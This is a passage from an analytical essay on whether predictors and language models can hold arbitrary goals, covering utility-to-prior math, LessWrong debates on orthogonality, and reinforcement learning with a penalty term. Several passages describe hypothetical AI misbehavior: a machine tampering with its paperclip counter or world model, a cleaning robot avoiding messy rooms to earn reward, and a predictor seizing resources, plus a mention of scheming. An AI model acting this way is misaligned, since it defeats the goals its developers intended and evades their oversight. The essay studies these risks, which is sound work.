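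The skeptic also couldn't see who would want to build an AI to rule the world, since democrats would distrust it and a dictator wouldn't welcome a superhuman rival. Another participant answered that competition will push owners to give their systems more and more control. High-frequency trading programs make trades within fractions of a second, so a firm that insisted on approving every trade would lose to one that didn't. The skeptic replied that these programs have only a limited job and an off switch. A firm can keep the switch without approving each trade, but someone still has to notice in time that the program is doing something wrong.

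## Language models and whether a predictor can pursue any goal

There is a formal reason to think that a machine that acts on its predictions can pursue any goal, because a simple formula turns almost any goal, whether eating dinner or making paperclips, into a set of expectations. The case against the paperclip maximizer would be much stronger if such a machine could pursue only some goals. Most people who have argued about the formula were discussing Friston rather than entirelyuseless, but the result is relevant to both.

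### Turning a goal into a prior

Suppose an agent can end up with an apple, an orange or nothing, and gives them utilities of 3, 1 and 0. To convert the utilities *u* into a prior *p*, make the probability of each outcome proportional to an exponential of its utility:

p(x) = exp(u(x) ÷ T) ÷ Z

*T* is a positive number called the temperature, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When *T* is 1, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, so *Z* is 23.80. The surprise of an outcome is minus the natural logarithm of its probability.

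| Outcome | Utility | Probability, T = 1 | Surprise, T = 1 | Probability, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Orange | 1 | 0.11 | 2.17 | 0.02 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.04 | 3.17 | 0.002 |

The apple is 2 units better than the orange and 2 units less surprising. The orange is 1 unit better than nothing and 1 unit less surprising. The differences in value and surprise are always equal in size when *T* is 1, because the logarithm undoes the exponential.

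An agent that minimizes expected surprise under this prior will therefore always take the apple, as a utility maximizer would. It also ranks gambles as a maximizer would, so calling it a predictor doesn't change what it does. For example, an even chance of an apple or nothing has an expected utility of 1.5, higher than the orange's 1, and an expected surprise of 1.67, lower than the orange's 2.17.

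A different agent might try to make its outcomes match the prior, and so take the apple only 84 percent of the time. This agent minimizes its average surprise minus the entropy of its choices, which measures how varied they are. The result is 0.17 − 0 = 0.17 if it always takes the apple and 0.52 − 0.52 = 0 if it matches the prior. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 brings the agent closer to the maximizer, and it then takes the apple 98 percent of the time. The difference grows over repeated choices. An agent that has to make the best choice twenty times in a row will succeed about 3 percent of the time at the higher temperature and 66 percent of the time at the lower one.

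A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Alexander's 2018 post about Friston objected to a looser version of the conversion, in which valuing apples at 3 and oranges at 1 means aiming for 75 percent apples and 25 percent oranges. The commenter wanted only apples, because they were better. A defender of the conversion asked why the commenter would then ever spend money on oranges, and in what sense an orange was worth 1 unit to someone who wouldn't pay 1 unit for it.

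I think the objector wins this exchange. In the defender's terms of prices, a shopper can pay a unit for an orange at a stall that has no apples and still take the apple whenever both are on offer.

 The 75 and 25 also come from treating the utilities themselves as odds. The exponential formula would give 88 and 12.

Another commenter pointed out that the conversion isn't exact. In standard decision theory, doubling all of an agent's utilities leaves its preferences unchanged, but here it has the same effect as halving the temperature. So the prior includes how reliably the agent acts on its preferences, which the utility function leaves out.

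The matching agent is a problem for one of entirelyuseless's arguments. The blogger inferred that people have no utility function from the fact that they sometimes prefer A to B and sometimes B to A. But the matching agent sometimes takes the orange over the apple even though its utilities never change. An observer would have to count many choices to tell fixed utilities from the absence of a utility function. If the utilities are fixed, the agent should take apples about seven times as often as oranges, whether or not "nothing" is also an option. The blogger's claim requires the odds to shift from one occasion to the next for no coherent reason. People's odds may well shift that way, but a few reversals don't show that they do.

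Alexander had asked what probability distribution could correspond to "maximize paperclips". A reader answered that each extra paperclip could make a possible world 10 percent more likely, or twice as likely if the agent really wanted paperclips. The formula breaks down if the world could hold any number of paperclips, because the weights 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on add up to infinity. Its defenders therefore restrict it to bounded utility functions, the kind that entirelyuseless recommends for dealing with the mugger. But a real maximizer would have only a finite amount of metal, so the restriction offers little protection.

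The conversion shows that a suitable prior exists for nearly any goal, but not that a machine would acquire that prior by learning. A machine that learns from experience comes to expect what usually happens, which does not include a world full of paperclips.

### "Non-orthogonal" predictors

A later LessWrong post, about how brains pursue goals they have never been rewarded for reaching, claimed that predictive processors are "non-orthogonal". It argued that they can't have just any final goal, because any goal they have must in some sense minimize surprise. But "in some sense" weakens the claim considerably, since making paperclips also minimizes surprise for a predictor with the right prior.

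The post then said that people gamble and seek novelty because the brain also learns from dopamine. A critic called this a recipe for scientific disaster, arguing that the theory can at first explain anything. Taken seriously, the critic said, it does favor some predictions, such as that animals like dark, quiet rooms, but when those turn out to be wrong its defenders either retreat to the version that explains everything or add patches. The post's author replied that evolution works by patching simple systems. That is a fair point about evolution, but it doesn't support the claim about goals, because if a second learning system can make a predictor gamble, another one might make it produce paperclips.

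Earlier in the exchange, the author had argued that we could train a neural network to play chess, build cars or take stars apart, but not to maximize its own error, because training consists of reducing that error. The critic accepted this but noted that it applies equally to stupid and clever networks, so it doesn't show how goals relate to intelligence.

The author's sequel, *self reference breaks the orthogonality thesis*, proposes a wider exception. A machine that tries to optimize the real world needs a model of the world, and the machine is part of that world. It could therefore satisfy its goal by corrupting the model so that it sees paperclips everywhere. To prevent this, the author argues, its designers must include "don't break the world model" among its values, so they can't give a powerful machine just any goal.

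One commenter distinguished two goals. If the goal is to maximize the number of paperclips that the machine's counter registers, a machine that tampers with the counter has achieved it. If the goal is real paperclips, the machine can evaluate each plan using the model it has now. That model might predict 1,000 real paperclips from running the factory and none from tampering, so the machine runs the factory. Another commenter added that an accurate model is useful for nearly any difficult task, so the machine has a reason to protect its model without separately valuing accuracy. Others pointed out that the thesis concerns only what is possible in principle. The sequel identifies a real engineering problem, since a designer who means the second goal can easily write the first, but it doesn't identify a goal that intelligence rules out.

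### Learning to predict text

Language models begin as pure predictors. Boris the Brave's *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) explains that, at the start of training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program then adjusts the model to make the correct token more likely, and repeats this tens of trillions of times. If an adjustment raises the correct token's probability from 50 to 60 percent, the model's surprise falls from 0.69 to 0.51.

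In the arm example, this corresponds to the half of the theory that covers perception. The model can reduce its error only by revising its predictions, because it can't change the text. The critic of the "non-orthogonal" post likewise distinguished adjusting a network to reduce surprise from training it to plan ways of avoiding surprise later. A language model's equivalent of the dark room would be a page that repeated one word, but a model in training gains nothing from wanting such a page, because it can't choose what it reads.

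When someone uses the finished model, a program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. The probabilities usually come from the formula used for the apple and the orange, with scores in place of utilities. If three tokens have scores of 3, 1 and 0, the program picks the first 84 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. A model used this way is a matching agent, and will give different answers to the same question on different days.

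A language model's apparent goals also depend on the text so far. It will continue the opening of a nurse's diary as a nurse, and it will try to continue the opening of a paperclip maximizer's diary as a paperclip maximizer. This fits entirelyuseless's view, because the model has picked up many people's habits without ranking every outcome. The paperclip example also shows that a predictor can imitate a goal that hardly anyone has. If the model were competent enough and controlled a factory, its imitation of a paperclip maximizer would produce real paperclips.

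Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, raises the possibility that a powerful predictor whose outputs influence its later inputs might learn to seize resources so that it receives only easily predicted inputs. This could happen if training rewarded low error on text that the model had affected. Ordinary training on a fixed body of text does this only indirectly, when people post a model's writing online and a later model learns from it.

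*Predictive Minds*, a 2023 paper, concludes that language models fit active inference except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results. When Filan interviewed him about the paper in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit gave the example of moving his hand, which immediately changes what he sees. The paper gives reasons to think the loop may soon close, and suggests that models might then try to reduce prediction error by changing the world.

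Language models can now observe some of the results of their actions. A model that writes and runs a program can read the error message and try again. But its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, usually stay the same while it works, so it doesn't learn from those results in any lasting way. When developers train a model on the results of its actions, they generally reward it for success at the task, so there is no particular reason for it to develop a preference for predictable surroundings.

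### Adding a reward

This further training is reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a question, and people or an automatic test score them. The training program then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A score can depend on a whole sequence of actions, such as whether a finished program works, so the model can learn strategies that are rewarded only at the end.

Developers often include a penalty for straying too far from the original model's predictions. With such a penalty, the ideal result of training is

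p(x) = q(x) × exp(r(x) ÷ T) ÷ Z

where *q* is the original model's probability for an answer, *r* is the answer's reward and *T* is now the strength of the penalty. This is the earlier formula with a learned starting point. Suppose the original model gives three answers probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 percent, and their rewards are 3, 1 and 0. When *T* is 1, the trained model gives them about 59, 24 and 18 percent. When *T* is 0.5, it gives the first answer about 93 percent. As the penalty approaches zero, the model approaches a maximizer of the reward, at least on the kinds of question it was trained on.

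Starting as a predictor doesn't prevent a machine from becoming something close to a maximizer, which counts against any argument that relies on the predictive origin alone. But the starting point affects which goals are easy to instill. An answer with an original probability of one in a trillion needs a reward advantage of about 28 times *T* to become as likely as an answer that was almost certain. The model would also have to produce the unlikely answer before anyone could reward it, which would take around a trillion attempts. Developers can get around this by rewarding small steps in the right direction. Still, the difficulty gives some support to the practical argument that some goals are much harder to instill than others. That argument is less reassuring about goals that resemble what people already do, such as acquiring money or deceiving a rival, because text is full of examples.

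The reward may also differ from what the developers intended. Kiefer's example is a cleaning robot that gets a reward when its sensors register no mess, and so avoids looking at messy rooms. Filan raised a similar problem about active inference with Kulveit, asking why someone who predicts that they will see a cup in their hand doesn't just look at a picture of a cup beside them.

Kiefer thinks that an agent trained only by reward could have no grounds for refusing this kind of shortcut, and that a more sophisticated agent should take it more often. This assumes that the agent pursues the reward itself. Alexander gives a reason to doubt that in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 post on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, yet a monk can use his brain to choose celibacy. A model might likewise keep to the habits of its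 training even when a shortcut would earn more reward.

Alexander argues mainly against the claim that language models are "just" next-token predictors. He says this confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does when it thinks. Brains also learn by predicting their next sensory input. A child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult who adds two numbers doesn't feel she is predicting anything.

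He supports this with work by the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will end. Claude has to track how many characters the line already contains. It represents this count as a position on a curve in six dimensions, and rotates such curves to compare the count with the full length of the line. Using a separate internal feature for each possible count would take a hundred features for a hundred-character line, while a single feature that rose with the count would be too imprecise. So even when the task is to predict the next token, the model does something more structured than looking up which token usually comes next.

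The result is good evidence about how a model calculates, but not about what it is trying to achieve. A reader of Astral Codex Ten raised a similar objection, that talk of prediction leaves out the motive for producing the next token. Alexander's argument therefore helps entirelyuseless less than it might seem to. If the training task doesn't determine what a system thinks about, we can't infer from the task that a trained predictor will want to predict, or that its goals will be modest or inconsistent.

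### Where the comparison with a brain fails

A body gives a brain some of its goals. In his interview with Filan, Kulveit says that active inference usually explains preferences with "fixed priors", which are expectations that evidence can't revise. He dislikes the field's term. If your body temperature drops, for example, your brain keeps expecting the normal temperature. From this you learn to expect that you'll wear a sweater when it is 10 degrees outside, and that expectation then works as a goal too. Kulveit doubts that DNA has room to specify a career, but it probably has enough to make an animal seek food and a mate.

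A language model that has only learned to predict text has nothing like the temperature prior, since training could revise any of its expectations. Reinforcement learning supplies a substitute, but the model's designers choose what to reward. They can train a model to be indifferent to nearly everything except passing a test, whereas evolution could hardly have produced an animal species that was indifferent to food and still survived. This weakens the inference from how people acquire their wants to how machines will, because much of what keeps human goals varied comes from needs that machines don't have.

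The comparison is also incomplete for prediction itself. *Across the Levels of Analysis* (Nair and Phillips, 2026) argues that explaining how people predict language requires more than probabilities estimated by machines. A model and a reader might expect the same next word but arrive at it in quite different ways.

Kiefer thinks the most important difference is physical. In a living thing, he argues, random fluctuations in the cells help produce the whole animal's behavior, and its desires can't be separated from its body. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations to work. He compares it to a sign made of flaming letters, where the fire carries the message but has no connection with what the letters mean. On his view, software agents have no motivation of their own, which he takes as a reason to doubt that they will spontaneously become successful schemers.

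One difficulty is that a program could pick a model's tokens using physical noise instead of numbers from an algorithm. Kiefer mentions such a change as a first step toward what he has in mind, though he thinks living things depend on their hardware much more thoroughly. The change would leave the probability of every token the same, and it is hard to see how it would make the model's behavior any safer. A machine that cares about nothing, in Kiefer's sense, may still reliably choose the actions that lead to more paperclips, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires.

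Kiefer also suggests that a "paperclip stabilizer" might be less threatening than a paperclip maximizer. Its prior would peak at a target of, say, 1,000 paperclips, whereas the maximizer's would rise with every extra one. Like a thermostat, the stabilizer would aim for a fixed level, so it would have no reason to turn the whole world into paperclips. It is still a concern, because it might go to great lengths to stop anyone from taking one of its paperclips. How far it went would depend on how steeply its surprise rose if the count fell to 999.
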